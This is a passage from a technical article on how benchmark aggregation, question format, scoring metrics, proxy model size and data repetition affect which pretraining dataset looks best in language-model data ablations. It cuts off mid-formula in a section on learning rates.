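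Without the 40/60 mix, the rankings are single-peaked, with the 60/40 mix in the middle. But the guarantee requires an odd number of benchmarks, and there are six. The 60/40 mix ties with DCLM and DCLM ties with FineWeb-Edu, yet the 60/40 mix beats FineWeb-Edu. The missing WinoGrande results could have broken the ties. If WinoGrande had ranked DCLM first, the 60/40 mix second and FineWeb-Edu third, DCLM would have beaten both by 4 to 3. If it had ranked the 60/40 mix first, that mix would have been the Condorcet winner.

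Wettig and colleagues compared four versions of the data on nine benchmarks. None of the three conditions holds there, but majority voting still gives a consistent ranking. The rebalanced data beats each other version on at least six of the nine benchmarks, followed by the DCLM filter, the FineWeb-Edu filter and the unfiltered text, which is also the order of the plain means. The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary, and *Beyond Arrow* reports similar cases. On OpenML, a collection of 80 datasets for testing classifiers, only four datasets met a condition, but majority voting gave a consistent ranking on 40, and on 61 one classifier beat each of the others by majority vote.

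Data ablations are therefore unlikely to meet the conditions, except when they compare a few settings of one filter or mix and the differences are larger than the noise. It makes more sense to run the majority vote and look for cycles. When no candidate beats all the others, Gordienko and colleagues recommend shortlisting the smallest group whose members each beat every candidate outside it, then choosing from that group based on what the model is for. For the five page selections with a cycle, the shortlist includes all five, so the vote doesn't eliminate any of them.

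### What ranks lose

Ranks show which training data did better on a benchmark but not by how much. Pages chosen to resemble HellaSwag beat pages chosen to resemble ARC-Easy on three of the five benchmarks, leading by 3.1 points on HellaSwag, 1.0 on PIQA and 2.6 on WinoGrande. The ARC-like pages lead by 7.0 points on ARC-Easy and 19.4 on MMLU. The HellaSwag-like pages would win a majority vote, but few developers would give up 19 points on MMLU for those three small gains.

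Ranks also exaggerate tiny differences. DCLM's 0.1-point lead over the 60/40 mix on HellaSwag counts as a whole place, the same as FineWeb-Edu's 1.5-point lead over that mix on ARC. Dehghani and colleagues describe a remedy that sorts accuracies into buckets one point wide and gives all scores in a bucket the same rank. With buckets that start at whole numbers, FineWeb-Edu overtakes DCLM on the SmolLM2 scores, with a mean rank of 2.33 against 2.50. If the buckets start at half points, DCLM is ahead again, by 2.33 to 2.42. Buckets remove some small differences, but two close scores on either side of an edge still get different ranks.

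HELM originally used mean win rate because its scenarios had different metrics, which could not sensibly be averaged. In 2025, its maintainers switched to mean scores for a new version, HELM Capabilities, because win rates depended on which models were compared and were very sensitive to small changes in score.

Ranks don't reflect the size of a gain, which is useful when one benchmark's gains are suspect. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many tasks a developer would have to include in a model's training data to bring it to the top of a leaderboard, assuming a perfect score on each included task. The median model on BIG-Bench Hard would need 13 of 24 tasks under the plain mean and 22 under mean win rate. On MMLU, it would need 16 of 57 subjects under the mean and 44.5 under win rate. Similarly, a dataset that happens to contain many of one benchmark's questions would gain a great deal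 on the average but rise at most a few places in that benchmark's ranking.

A typical data ablation uses seven or eight benchmarks that all report accuracy, so it does not have the incompatible metrics that led HELM to use ranks. Mean rank is more useful for checking the average score than for replacing it. When the two disagree about which of two datasets is better, as they do for FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, the reason is usually that one dataset has large leads on a few benchmarks or that the table includes an extra candidate dataset. The individual scores will show which reason applies.

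## How the question format changes which data looks best

Averages and votes both start from one score per benchmark, but a benchmark such as ARC-Challenge specifies only a list of questions. The tester still decides how to word the prompt, whether to show the model the answer choices, and how to turn the model's probabilities into a score. Gu and colleagues collected the ARC-Challenge scores that different publications had reported for the same open models, and added scores from their own evaluation standard.

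| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Llama 2 paper | Llama 3 model card | Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 59.4 | 49.4 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.2 | | 78.6 | 79.3 |
| MPT-7B | 47.7 | 42.6 | | 45.7 |
| Falcon-7B | 47.9 | 42.4 | | 49.7 |
| *Solved examples in the prompt* | 25 | 0 | 25 | 5 |
| *Format* | Cloze | Cloze | Multiple-choice | Either |

Llama 3 8B leads Llama 2 13B by 0.8 points on the leaderboard and by 11.0 in the model card. The gap between Falcon-7B and MPT-7B also varies, even though all six of their scores use the cloze format. Falcon-7B leads by 0.2 points on the leaderboard and by 4.0 under Gu and colleagues' standard, but trails by 0.2 in the Llama 2 paper.

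### What each choice measures

The multiple-choice format requires a model to connect letters with answers, so training on text with many quizzes and exam papers can raise the model's score, whatever subjects they cover. A hybrid format lists the possible answers without letters and scores the full text of each, so the model can still compare them.

A tester who scores full answers then chooses how to correct ℓ(*a*), the log-probability the model gives answer *a* after the question. The character score divides ℓ(*a*) by the answer's length. The PMI (pointwise mutual information) score is ℓ(*a*) − ln P(*a*), where P(*a*) is the answer's probability without the question. The table applies both corrections to the earlier question of why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one, using invented values for P(*a*).

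| Answer | ℓ(*a*) | Character score | ln P(*a*) | PMI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It carries heat away from the hand | −13.6 | **−0.40** | −20.0 | 6.4 |
| It gives off cold air | −10.5 | −0.50 | −18.6 | **8.1** |
| It has no heat | −8.4 | −0.60 | −13.9 | 5.5 |
| It is wet | **−7.2** | −0.80 | −10.1 | 2.9 |

The same probabilities lead to three different choices, shown in bold, and only the character score gives the right answer. PMI selects the cold air because the question mentions cold, which makes that answer much more likely than it would be without the question. PMI does better on other questions. Gu and colleagues tested the corrections on 15 models, and for all 15 the character score gave the highest accuracy on HellaSwag and PMI gave the highest on OpenBookQA.

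The number of solved examples in the prompt matters because the examples show the model what kind of answer the tester wants. Without them, the score depends partly on whether the training text contained questions in a similar layout.

The last choice is the metric. Accuracy gives a model nothing until the right answer overtakes all the others. Two alternatives use the model's probabilities directly, where *s* is an answer's score after any correction:

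answer probability = exp(*s* of the right answer)

conditional answer probability = exp(*s* of the right answer) / sum of exp(*s*) over all the answers

With character scores, the spoon model's answer probability is exp(−0.40) = 0.67, its average (geometric mean) probability per character of the right answer. Its conditional answer probability is 0.29, barely above the 0.25 of a model with no preference, although the question counts as fully correct for accuracy.

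Answer probability doesn't depend on the wrong answers, so the dataset that looks best by answer probability may not look best by accuracy. Suppose a model trained on other data gives the right answer a character score of −0.30 and the wrong answer "It gives off cold air" a score of −0.25. The model gets the question wrong, but its answer probability is 0.74, higher than the first model's 0.67. Training on text written in the style of the benchmark's answers could raise answer probability this way without helping a model tell right answers from wrong ones.

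### Two setups, two opposite rankings

In October 2026, Qian and colleagues at the University of Oslo measured how much such choices matter in a data ablation. They used the same 26 models as in their comparison of task means and category means. Each model had 2 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens of Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish. In each language, four of the corpora were web text, mostly written by people in that language, and two or three were machine-translated from English. The team tested every model at 11 points in training, from 2 billion to 100 billion tokens, on 80 tasks across the four languages.

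They began by testing six Norwegian models in two ways. Both methods used five solved examples and took the best result from several wordings of each prompt.

| | Setup A | Setup B |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Cloze | Multiple-choice |
| Correction | None | Character |
| Metric | Accuracy | Answer probability |
| Rescaling | Chance correction | z-score |
| Average | Over categories | Over tasks |

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. Without ties, it is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it runs from 1 to −1. It was −0.6 between these two setups, which means they put 12 of the 15 possible pairs of the six datasets in opposite orders. The model trained on MADLAD-400, a web corpus, ranked first under setup A and last under setup B. The models trained on two of the machine-translated corpora rose from the bottom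 of the ranking to the top.

The setups differ in five choices, so the comparison doesn't show which choice reversed the order. Setup B's combination of multiple-choice format and answer probability probably contributed. Dividing by length has no effect when every answer is a single letter, so the metric is the probability that the model gives the right letter. A model that spreads its probability equally over A, B, C and D scores 0.25 even if it knows nothing about the question. A model that puts 0.10 on the right letter, 0.05 on each wrong letter and the rest on ordinary words scores only 0.10, although it ranks the right letter above the wrong ones. At 2 billion parameters, setup B may therefore measure how readily a model answers with a letter more than what it knows.

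### Choosing a setup without a right answer

Nobody knows the true ranking of the six corpora, so Qian and colleagues judged each setup by three properties that a useful score should have.

- **Monotonicity:** the score should rise as training goes on. They calculated the rank correlation between a model's training tokens and its scores, then averaged it over the models.
- **Non-randomness:** the best model should stand well clear of guessing. They divided the gap between its final score and the chance score by the noise, which they estimated from how much each model's score varied over its last five checkpoints (saved copies of the model).
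- **Ranking consistency:** the order of the models should not change from one checkpoint to the next. They averaged Kendall's tau between neighbouring checkpoints, leaving out the early part of training.

They then compared pairs of setups that differed in only one choice and counted how often each option did better, averaged over the three properties. The table gives these win rates for the 2-billion-parameter models and for three multilingual models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

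| Choice | Best option, 2-billion-parameter models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Cloze, 76% | Cloze, 61% |
| Correction | Character, 55% | Character |
| Metric | Answer probability, 93% | Answer probability, 63% |
| Solved examples | Five rather than none, 70% | Five |
| Prompt wording | Several rather than one | Several |
| Average | Over tasks, 56% | Over tasks |
| Rescaling | Chance correction or none | No clear winner |
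| Writing out answers | Random sampling, 64% | Not tested |

The last row applies only to tasks where the model writes its own answer. A tester can take the most likely token at each step or draw tokens at random according to their probabilities.

Format and metric made the most difference. Among the smaller models, accuracy won only 6% of its comparisons and the multiple-choice format won 20%. Neither setup in the Norwegian example follows the study's recommendations, since A uses accuracy and B uses the multiple-choice format. PMI separated the models from chance better than the other corrections did, but its scores often did not rise during training.

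These gaps were narrower with the larger models. Accuracy's win rate rose to 37% and multiple-choice's to 38%. On ranking consistency alone, multiple-choice rose from 33% to 71%. The hybrid format did best on the Norwegian tasks. These changes fit the idea that a model needs a certain amount of training before its choice of answer letter reflects what it has learned, but they come from three models that differ in architecture, data and length of training. Three models form only three pairs, so swapping two adjacent models in a ranking moves Kendall's tau from 1 to 0.33.

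Qian and colleagues warn that a setup could do well on all three properties and still measure a narrow ability, or miss differences that matter later. A spelling test, for example, would probably do well on all three, since spelling improves steadily with training and some corpora contain more careful spelling than others. In one of their own results, a property rose without more signal. Taking the best of several prompt wordings beat taking their mean on non-randomness in 80% of comparisons. But the team compared the best score with the chance level of a single try, and the best of several tries is higher than their mean even when a model is guessing.

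This caution applies most to answer probability. It does well on monotonicity because it rises smoothly during training, but it would rise the same way if the model were only becoming more fluent in the style of the answers. The study makes a good case for using answer probability to detect small differences between datasets. A separate check is needed to tell whether those differences concern knowledge, such as whether conditional answer probability, which also counts the wrong answers, ranks the datasets in the same order.

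### SmolLM2's second look at its web text

A change in question format contributed to a decision about training data at Hugging Face. In the first ablations for SmolLM2, which used the cloze format as FineWeb's tests had, FineWeb-Edu beat DCLM on MMLU, and Ben Allal and colleagues started the main run with the 60/40 mix. As training went on, the cloze score on MMLU levelled off, while the multiple-choice score, normally close to 25% for models this small, began to climb.

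The team then ran new ablations from a checkpoint of the main model. To test each mix without a full run, they continued training the model on it while lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) to zero. Models trained on more DCLM scored slightly higher on multiple-choice MMLU, so after 8 trillion tokens the team switched to 40% FineWeb-Edu and 60% DCLM. Scores at the end of each stage were as follows.

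| Tokens so far | FineWeb-Edu/DCLM ratio in the stage | MMLU, multiple-choice | ARC | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 trillion | 60/40 | 29.6 | 60.0 | 42.0 | 66.2 | 76.4 |
| 8 trillion | 60/40 | 38.0 | 60.1 | 42.4 | 65.3 | 76.5 |
| 10 trillion | 40/60 | 42.5 | 58.7 | 41.4 | 66.3 | 77.3 |

After the switch, scores on ARC and OpenBookQA fell slightly, while scores on HellaSwag and PIQA rose. All four changes match the original ablations, in which FineWeb-Edu beat DCLM on ARC and OpenBookQA and lost to it on HellaSwag and PIQA. The changes are small, though, and the team also replaced its code data and added mathematical text in the same stage. MMLU's rise of 4.6 points is weak evidence about the mix, because the score had risen by 8.3 points in the previous stage with the old ratio.

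The new ablations also differed from the old ones in their starting model, which had already been trained on 8 trillion tokens, including several passes through FineWeb-Edu. DCLM may therefore have helped only because its text was new to the model. But the question format could also explain the gain, because the DCLM filter selects pages that resemble instructions and answers, and such text is likely to help a model follow a question layout. DCLM's large leads on MMLU and CommonsenseQA in the study by Nezhurina and colleagues support this explanation, since they probably owe much to the question format.

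### Training on the test task

If the question format can decide which data looks best, some apparent gains in knowledge may be gains in taking tests. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) makes this argument about progress between generations of models. The three define "training on the test task" as using knowledge of the evaluation when training, for instance by adding question-and-answer templates to the pretraining text. They distinguish this from training on the test questions themselves and do not consider it cheating. They count choosing pretraining data through benchmark ablations as an implicit form of it. By that definition, Hugging Face trained on the test task when it used benchmark scores to set the FineWeb-Edu threshold.

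They compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They estimated each model's pretraining compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens and fitted a curve to accuracy against compute, with an extra term for the average lead of the newer models. At equal compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

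They then fine-tuned every model, meaning they trained it briefly on a small specialised dataset. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks. Both leads shrank to 0.5 points. The researchers also changed the format, with these results for the gap between the newer and older models, in points:

| Benchmark | Cloze | Multiple-choice | Multiple-choice after fine-tuning |
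|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The gap appears on all three benchmarks in one format and nearly vanishes in the other, which practice at multiple-choice questions would explain but memorised test questions would not. Training on the fine-tuning questions for MMLU also closed the gaps on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, so the models seem to have learned the format. In a further check, fine-tuning only the older models gave them a lead of 8.6 points on MMLU over their untouched versions, and fine-tuning both groups afterwards removed that lead.

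The choice of data may still matter despite these results, because the regression estimates one average gap between two large groups, and datasets within a group could differ a great deal. With architecture and token count held equal, FineWeb-Edu beat FineWeb by 4 points on MMLU in cloze format, where practice with answer letters doesn't help. The same goes for FineWeb-Edu's lead on ARC and DCLM's on HellaSwag in the SmolLM2 ablations. The argument casts more doubt on leads that appear only in multiple-choice format, such as DCLM's on MMLU.

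### Fine-tuning every model before the test

A broader version of the challenge concerns disagreement between benchmarks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, proposed fine-tuning each model on a benchmark's training questions before testing it on that benchmark. They did this on 24 benchmarks for 61 models, some of them base models and others already trained to follow instructions. For each model and benchmark, they tried three learning rates and kept the fine-tuned model that did best on held-out questions, which left 1,464 models.

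They then ranked the models on each benchmark and calculated Kendall's tau for all 276 pairs of benchmarks. Fine-tuning raised the average tau from 0.52 to 0.76, so the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order rose from about 76% to 88%. Agreement improved for all but two pairs of benchmarks. One of the two exceptions was CommonsenseQA and SocialIQA, where tau fell from 0.72 to 0.59. Putting five solved examples in the prompt, which prepares a model much less than fine-tuning does, raised the average to 0.61.

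This is some evidence that many task-level reversals come from unequal preparation, and that one benchmark would be nearly enough once every model had practised. The evidence is limited because the 61 models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and a larger model usually beats a smaller one on almost any test. Zhang and colleagues also calculated the average tau within groups of similar models.

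| Models compared | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All 61 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| 1 to 2 billion parameters | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 billion | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 billion | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| Pythia family | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Yi family | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The two families show that the agreement comes from differences in training compute. The eight Pythia models were trained on the same text and the same number of tokens, but the largest took about 170 times as much compute as the smallest. Once fine-tuning had taught them the tasks, the benchmarks ranked them mostly by size. The Yi models' compute differs by less than a factor of two, and fine-tuning barely increased the benchmarks' agreement on how to rank them. At a tau of 0.30, two benchmarks order about 65% of model pairs the same way, compared with 50%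 by chance.

A data ablation resembles the Yi family more than the Pythia family because it holds compute exactly equal. Fine-tuning first is therefore unlikely to bring the agreement between the benchmarks' rankings of datasets close to 0.76. The group with 1 to 2 billion parameters, the usual size for ablations, gained almost nothing. Some of the remaining disagreement must be noise, because models of equal size have similar scores and small errors can change their order. The groups also mix architectures and training lengths, so they are only a rough guide to models that differ only in data.

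### What equal preparation can do for data ablations

Short training runs also limit the method. In the older models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied, scores on multiple-choice MMLU stayed near chance until pretraining compute reached about 1.3 × 10²² operations. Fine-tuning on 16,000 questions lowered that threshold to 1.1 × 10²¹, and 64,000 questions lowered it to 5.6 × 10²⁰. By their formula, training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 350 billion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²¹ operations, so the model would be guessing among the answer letters without fine-tuning but should score above chance with it. FineWeb's short runs of 28 billion tokens use about 2.9 × 10²⁰, which is too little to score above chance with or without fine-tuning.

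*It's All Training* (2026) tested whether the training data explained the results of a 600-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH, a corpus of synthetic text that includes instructions and answer formats. It compared this model with two otherwise identical models, one trained on English Wikipedia and the other on a collection of educational PDFs. Neither of these two could give valid multiple-choice answers, so both were fine-tuned on about 100,000 conversations and 40,000 multiple-choice questions to try to equalise the models' preparation.

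The SYNTH model still led by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 on open-ended ones. The researchers conclude that its advantage is not only one of format. The open-ended tests are better evidence for this because they don't involve answer letters. On multiple-choice MMLU, the other two models remained at chance (24.0% and 25.6%), so fine-tuning had not prepared them for that test. By the same formula, each had used only about 5.5 × 10²⁰ operations, at the edge of the range where fine-tuning could help the older models. Fine-tuning added only 0.2% to their compute, while the SYNTH model had trained on the formats throughout pretraining.

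Giving every model the same fine-tuning before comparing them is most useful for judging which leads matter to a developer. If a dataset's lead disappears after this fine-tuning, the lead is a poor reason to choose that dataset for a model that will go through instruction training anyway. A lead that remains is more likely to reflect something the model learned from the pretraining text. Three passes over 30 million tokens of questions use 90 million tokens, about 0.03% of a 350-billion-token training run. Checking four datasets on seven benchmarks, with three learning rates each, takes 84 short fine-tuning runs.

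Scoring every benchmark in both formats takes even less compute, because it needs no further training. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) reports such a comparison for 22 models. If a dataset wins in cloze format and loses in multiple-choice, as FineWeb-Edu appears to do against DCLM on MMLU, the two scores separate what the text taught about the subject from what it taught about answering questions, while a single score would combine them.

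## When the ranking changes with model size and training stage

Developers compare datasets on small proxy models because comparing them at full size takes too much compute. Magnusson and colleagues built DataDecide, a suite of 1,050 models, to study this practice. Its largest models have only about 1 billion parameters, yet the suite took about 820,000 GPU hours, three times what Hugging Face used for the main run of SmolLM3. Proxy models are worth using only if the dataset that performs best in small models also performs best in the large one. A ranking has a crossover when one dataset leads in small models and another leads in large ones.

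A formula that researchers often fit to training results shows how a crossover can happen. As the training compute *C* grows, a model's loss falls roughly along the curve

loss = *A* / *C*^α + *E*

where *E* is the floor that the loss approaches, *A* sets how far above the floor it starts, and α sets how quickly it falls. Suppose two datasets have the same α, but dataset 2 has the lower *A* and dataset 1 has the lower floor. Dataset 2 then leads until the compute reaches

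*C** = ((*A*₁ − *A*₂) / (*E*₂ − *E*₁))^(1/α)

and dataset 1 leads from then on. Simple, uniform text might behave like dataset 2, because a small model learns it quickly and then has little left to gain. If one dataset has both the lower *A* and the lower floor, the curves never cross.

### Decision accuracy

The 25 datasets in DataDecide include C4, RefinedWeb, FineWeb-Edu, and many variants of DCLM and of Dolma, an open mix of web text and other sources. Some variants leave out a source such as program code, and others apply a stricter filter. Every model trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, so the 150-million-parameter models trained on 15 billion tokens and the largest on 100 billion. Because larger models also trained on more tokens, the experiment can't separate the effects of model size and training length.

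Magnusson and colleagues tested the models in cloze format on ten benchmarks, made up of FineWeb's suite (counting ARC's two sets separately) and BoolQ. They ranked the datasets by the accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter models, averaged over three random seeds, and treated this as the true ranking. Decision accuracy is the share of dataset pairs in which the same dataset wins with both the proxy models and the 1-billion-parameter models. Here is an invented example with four datasets.

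| Dataset | Proxy model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 41.0 | 52.5 |
| B | 40.2 | 53.1 |
| C | 38.9 | 49.0 |
| D | 37.5 | 50.2 |

Four datasets form six pairs. The proxy ranks four of the pairs correctly and gets A against B and C against D wrong, so its decision accuracy is 4/6, or 67%. Random guessing would give 50% on average. When there are no ties, decision accuracy equals (1 + Kendall's tau) / 2.

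The 25 datasets form 300 pairs. Ranking the datasets by the average score of a 150-million-parameter model gives a decision accuracy of about 80%, so about 60 pairs end up in the wrong order. Training such a model takes about 2% of the compute needed for a 1-billion-parameter model.

Decision accuracy doesn't measure how much performance a wrong choice loses. In the example, a developer who relies on the proxy chooses A and loses 0.6 points, but a loss of 6 points would count the same. The 80% also includes easy pairs, such as a well-filtered dataset against a much weaker one. The share of correct decisions is probably lower for a team choosing between two settings of one filter.

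Magnusson and colleagues also tried to predict crossovers by fitting curves like the one above to several small models and extrapolating to the largest size. For the same compute, none of the eight variants they tried led to better decisions than ranking the datasets at one small size. Even when fitted to every size below the largest, the five best variants mispredicted the final accuracy by about 3 points on average. That error is larger than the combined effect of FineWeb's three filters, which was about one point.

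Ranking datasets at one model size can't show which pairs will switch order at another, so its 80% accuracy suggests that most pairs keep their order between 150 million and 1 billion parameters. The fitted trends often crossed, but the researchers could not easily tell real crossovers from noise.

### Benchmarks that need more compute

Decision accuracy varies widely between benchmarks. On ARC-Easy, proxies rank the datasets reliably with about 100,000 times less compute than the target models need, and MMLU also takes little compute to predict. On HellaSwag, SocialIQA and WinoGrande, the proxies give little information below a certain amount of compute, and above it their decision accuracy climbs steadily. On BoolQ, the only proxies that did better than chance were partly trained copies of the 1-billion-parameter target models.

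A very small model scores near chance on several of the ten benchmarks, so differences in its average score probably come mostly from ARC and MMLU, the benchmarks on which FineWeb-Edu gains most. A developer who uses a smaller proxy model with the same benchmarks may therefore bias the comparison towards educational text.

A smooth learning curve doesn't guarantee that a benchmark can tell datasets apart. In the competition on early testing, TII found that HellaSwag scores rose smoothly and separated models of 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters. But when the organisers compared two 1-billion-parameter models, one trained on FineWeb alone and the other on a mix of FineWeb-Edu, code and mathematics, their HellaSwag scores were similar. HellaSwag scored zero on the organisers' measure of how well a benchmark detects scientific training data. The measure replaces negative values with zero, so a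 zero could also mean that the web-only model scored higher.

### Why answer probability predicts better at small scale

Answer probability can improve while accuracy stays the same. Suppose better data raises the right answer's log-probability per character from −0.90 to −0.70, while a wrong answer stays at −0.60. The model still picks the wrong answer, so its accuracy doesn't change, but its answer probability rises from 0.41 to 0.50. In a very small model most questions are like this, so accuracy stays close to chance while answer probability already differs between datasets.

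Qian and colleagues also found that answer probability gave the steadiest signal, but unlike Magnusson and colleagues, they had no larger models to check it against. When Magnusson and colleagues used answer probability, decision accuracy on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag exceeded 80% at 0.01% of the target compute, roughly what it takes to train a 10-million-parameter model. They measured answer probability in the small models but checked the resulting rankings against the large models' accuracy. On two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP, switching to answer probability raised decision accuracy from roughly chance to 80%.

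Answer probability's advantage over accuracy fades as the proxies approach the target's size. On some benchmarks, answer probability ranks the datasets about equally well at every scale, while accuracy improves and eventually ranks them better. This is likely because answer probability doesn't account for the wrong answers, which matter more once a model can often get the question right. On two maths benchmarks, answer probability helped only when the researchers also ranked the large models by it, but few developers care about a large model's answer probability.

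Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, tested small models on worked solutions to the benchmark questions instead of the benchmark's answer options. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote the solutions, and the researchers measured how well each small model predicted every token. Their best measure checks whether the next token of the solution is among the model's five most likely guesses, and gives common tokens more weight. Proxies with 4 million parameters reached a decision accuracy above 85% on the DataDecide datasets, using about 1/100,000 of the target compute. Benchmark accuracy needs about 10,000 times as much compute as this measure to reach the same decision accuracy.

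A small model can follow a solution that it could never produce, which explains why the method works so early. However, Patel and colleagues picked the best of 80 measures using the same 25 datasets on which they report its success. No measure was best across their experiments, so new datasets might favour another one. They also have not tested the method for choosing data by its effect on hard reasoning tasks.

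### A reversal between 240 million and 1 billion parameters

The average score can hide a benchmark category in which the better dataset changes with model size. Fan and colleagues compared mixtures built on FineWeb-Edu with those built on RefinedWeb at both of their model sizes. The table shows FineWeb-Edu's lead after pretraining, in points.

| Category | 240 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
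|---|---|---|
| Science | +2.1 | +2.5 |
| Commonsense | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Semantic understanding | +1.0 | −1.3 |
| Language inference | +5.0 | −4.4 |

For science and commonsense, the small models predicted the direction and rough size of the effect. For language inference, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the small models favoured FineWeb-Edu and the larger ones favoured RefinedWeb. Fan and colleagues conclude that developers should test data at more than one model size before a full training run.

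That advice is sensible, but the reversal is weak evidence for it. The language inference category has four benchmarks, two of which have only 56 and 277 questions. One question on the smallest moves the category average by 0.45 points, as much as 175 questions on the largest. The 1-billion-parameter models also averaged only 43% to 44% after fine-tuning, barely better than guessing. Guessing gives about 42%, because two of the tests have three possible answers and two have two. Near chance, a score depends heavily on which label a model tends to choose, and a different mixture can change that tendency without making the model better at inference.

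Fan and colleagues write that the reversal persists in a weaker form after fine-tuning, but among their fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter models, FineWeb-Edu scored slightly higher on average, 44.1% to 43.2%. The mixtures' code also came from different collections, which may explain part of the reversal.

### From pretraining to fine-tuning

Developers choose data by testing base models, but most people use models that have had further training. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned all their models on a public collection of instructions and answers. For each benchmark, they calculated the correlation between the nine mixtures' scores before and after fine-tuning.

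| Benchmark | 240 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| PIQA | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| BoolQ | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| SocialIQA | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| WinoGrande | −0.31 | 0.32 |

Fine-tuning barely changed HellaSwag's ranking of the mixtures. The share of code in a mixture has a large effect on HellaSwag scores, and a short period of instruction training does not undo it. In the smaller models, mixtures that scored higher on WinoGrande before fine-tuning tended to score slightly lower than the others afterwards. But with only nine mixtures, neither WinoGrande correlation differs clearly from zero, so it is safest to assume that a WinoGrande lead in a base model of this size does not help predict how the fine-tuned model will perform. The same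 holds for OpenBookQA.

The average correlation across all 20 benchmarks rose from 0.49 in the smaller models to 0.59 in the larger ones. Much of the increase came from CommonsenseQA and SocialIQA, so a 240-million-parameter proxy poorly predicts how data will affect a fine-tuned model on those two benchmarks.

In DataDecide, the ranking of training data on BoolQ in small models did not predict the ranking in larger ones. Here, though, the ranking holds after fine-tuning, perhaps because each mixture gives a model a lasting tendency to answer "yes" or "no".

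### Duplicates that a small sample misses

Some crossovers arise because small experiments sample only a small fraction of the data. As the FineWeb team's example of 100 identical snapshots shows, a run of 28 billion tokens rarely includes the same page twice, unless the page belongs to a very large cluster of duplicates. FineWeb held about 36 trillion tokens before deduplication, so a page with 200,000 copies, such as a template that thousands of sites share, would still appear about 156 times in the short run. The run can therefore reveal the harm from huge clusters but not from small ones.

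Longer runs shrink this blind spot but don't remove it. Penedo and colleagues chose to remove duplicates within each of the 96 snapshots but not between them, partly because of results from 350-billion-token runs. This left 20 trillion tokens, so a page that survived in every snapshot would appear about 1.7 times in such a run, but 96 times in one full pass through the data. They explain the result by arguing that removing small clusters does more harm than good, and the text left after stricter removal was worse, which supports this. But their runs could not measure the harm of training on a page 96 times, which would affect only developers who train on most of FineWeb.

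### Repetition rates that change with the length of the run

The opposite problem arises when good data is scarce, because a short test run may use a small, high-quality dataset only once or twice while the full run repeats it dozens of times. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by mixing FineWeb with WikiText, a set of only 117 million tokens from Wikipedia's best articles, and looking for the mix that gave the lowest loss on unseen WikiText.

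For a model with 1.17 billion parameters and a full run of 3.74 billion tokens, the best mix was 85% FineWeb and 15% WikiText, which meant about five passes over WikiText. When the researchers trained the same model on a sixteenth of the tokens, the best mix was pure WikiText, because the short run made only two passes over it. Using pure WikiText in the full run would have meant 32 passes.

They correct for this by shrinking the scarce dataset by the same factor as the run. If the full run has *T* tokens and a share *h* of them comes from a dataset of *n* tokens, the model reads that dataset *Th*/*n* times. Dividing both *T* and *n* by 16 leaves the number of readings unchanged. With this correction, the short run missed by only 0.10.

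The correction failed for the smallest model, which has 30 million parameters. That model does best with about 24 repetitions, and the reduced dataset had too little distinct text left for it. The researchers also reached an error of 0.09 without the correction by adding a second short run, twice as long as the first, and extrapolating, but this used 19% of the full run's tokens instead of 6%. Zhou and colleagues judged every mix by loss on curated text, so the experiment does not show how much the mismatch changes benchmark scores.

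Their proxies were shorter runs of the same model. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, varied the model's size instead and found that the ranking did reverse. They took 100 million tokens of mathematical text and varied how often the model read them, adding general web text in a fixed proportion. At 50 million parameters, 16 passes gave a lower loss than 8. At 80 million parameters, 8 passes were better, and at 520 million they were better in all twelve paired runs, by about 0.5 in loss. With a gap of that size, the model trained with 8 passes gives the correct next token about 1.7 times as much probability on average. Larger models memorise repeated text faster, so a repetition rate that helps a small proxy can harm the larger model.

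A stricter filter leaves less data, so a long final training run repeats that data more often than a short ablation does. Short ablations therefore make strict filters look better than they will in the final run.

### One learning rate for every dataset

Data ablations hold all training settings fixed so that only the data differs. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that this makes the comparison less fair, because developers tune the final run's settings to their chosen dataset. They trained 125-million-parameter models on DCLM and on a version with stricter removal of repeated text. At the lower of two ordinary learning rates, DCLM had the lower loss and the higher average on five benchmarks. At a slightly higher rate, the stricter version did better on both measures.

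A single training step shows why. If η is the learning rate, the step changes the loss on test text by approximately

−η*a* + ½η²*b*

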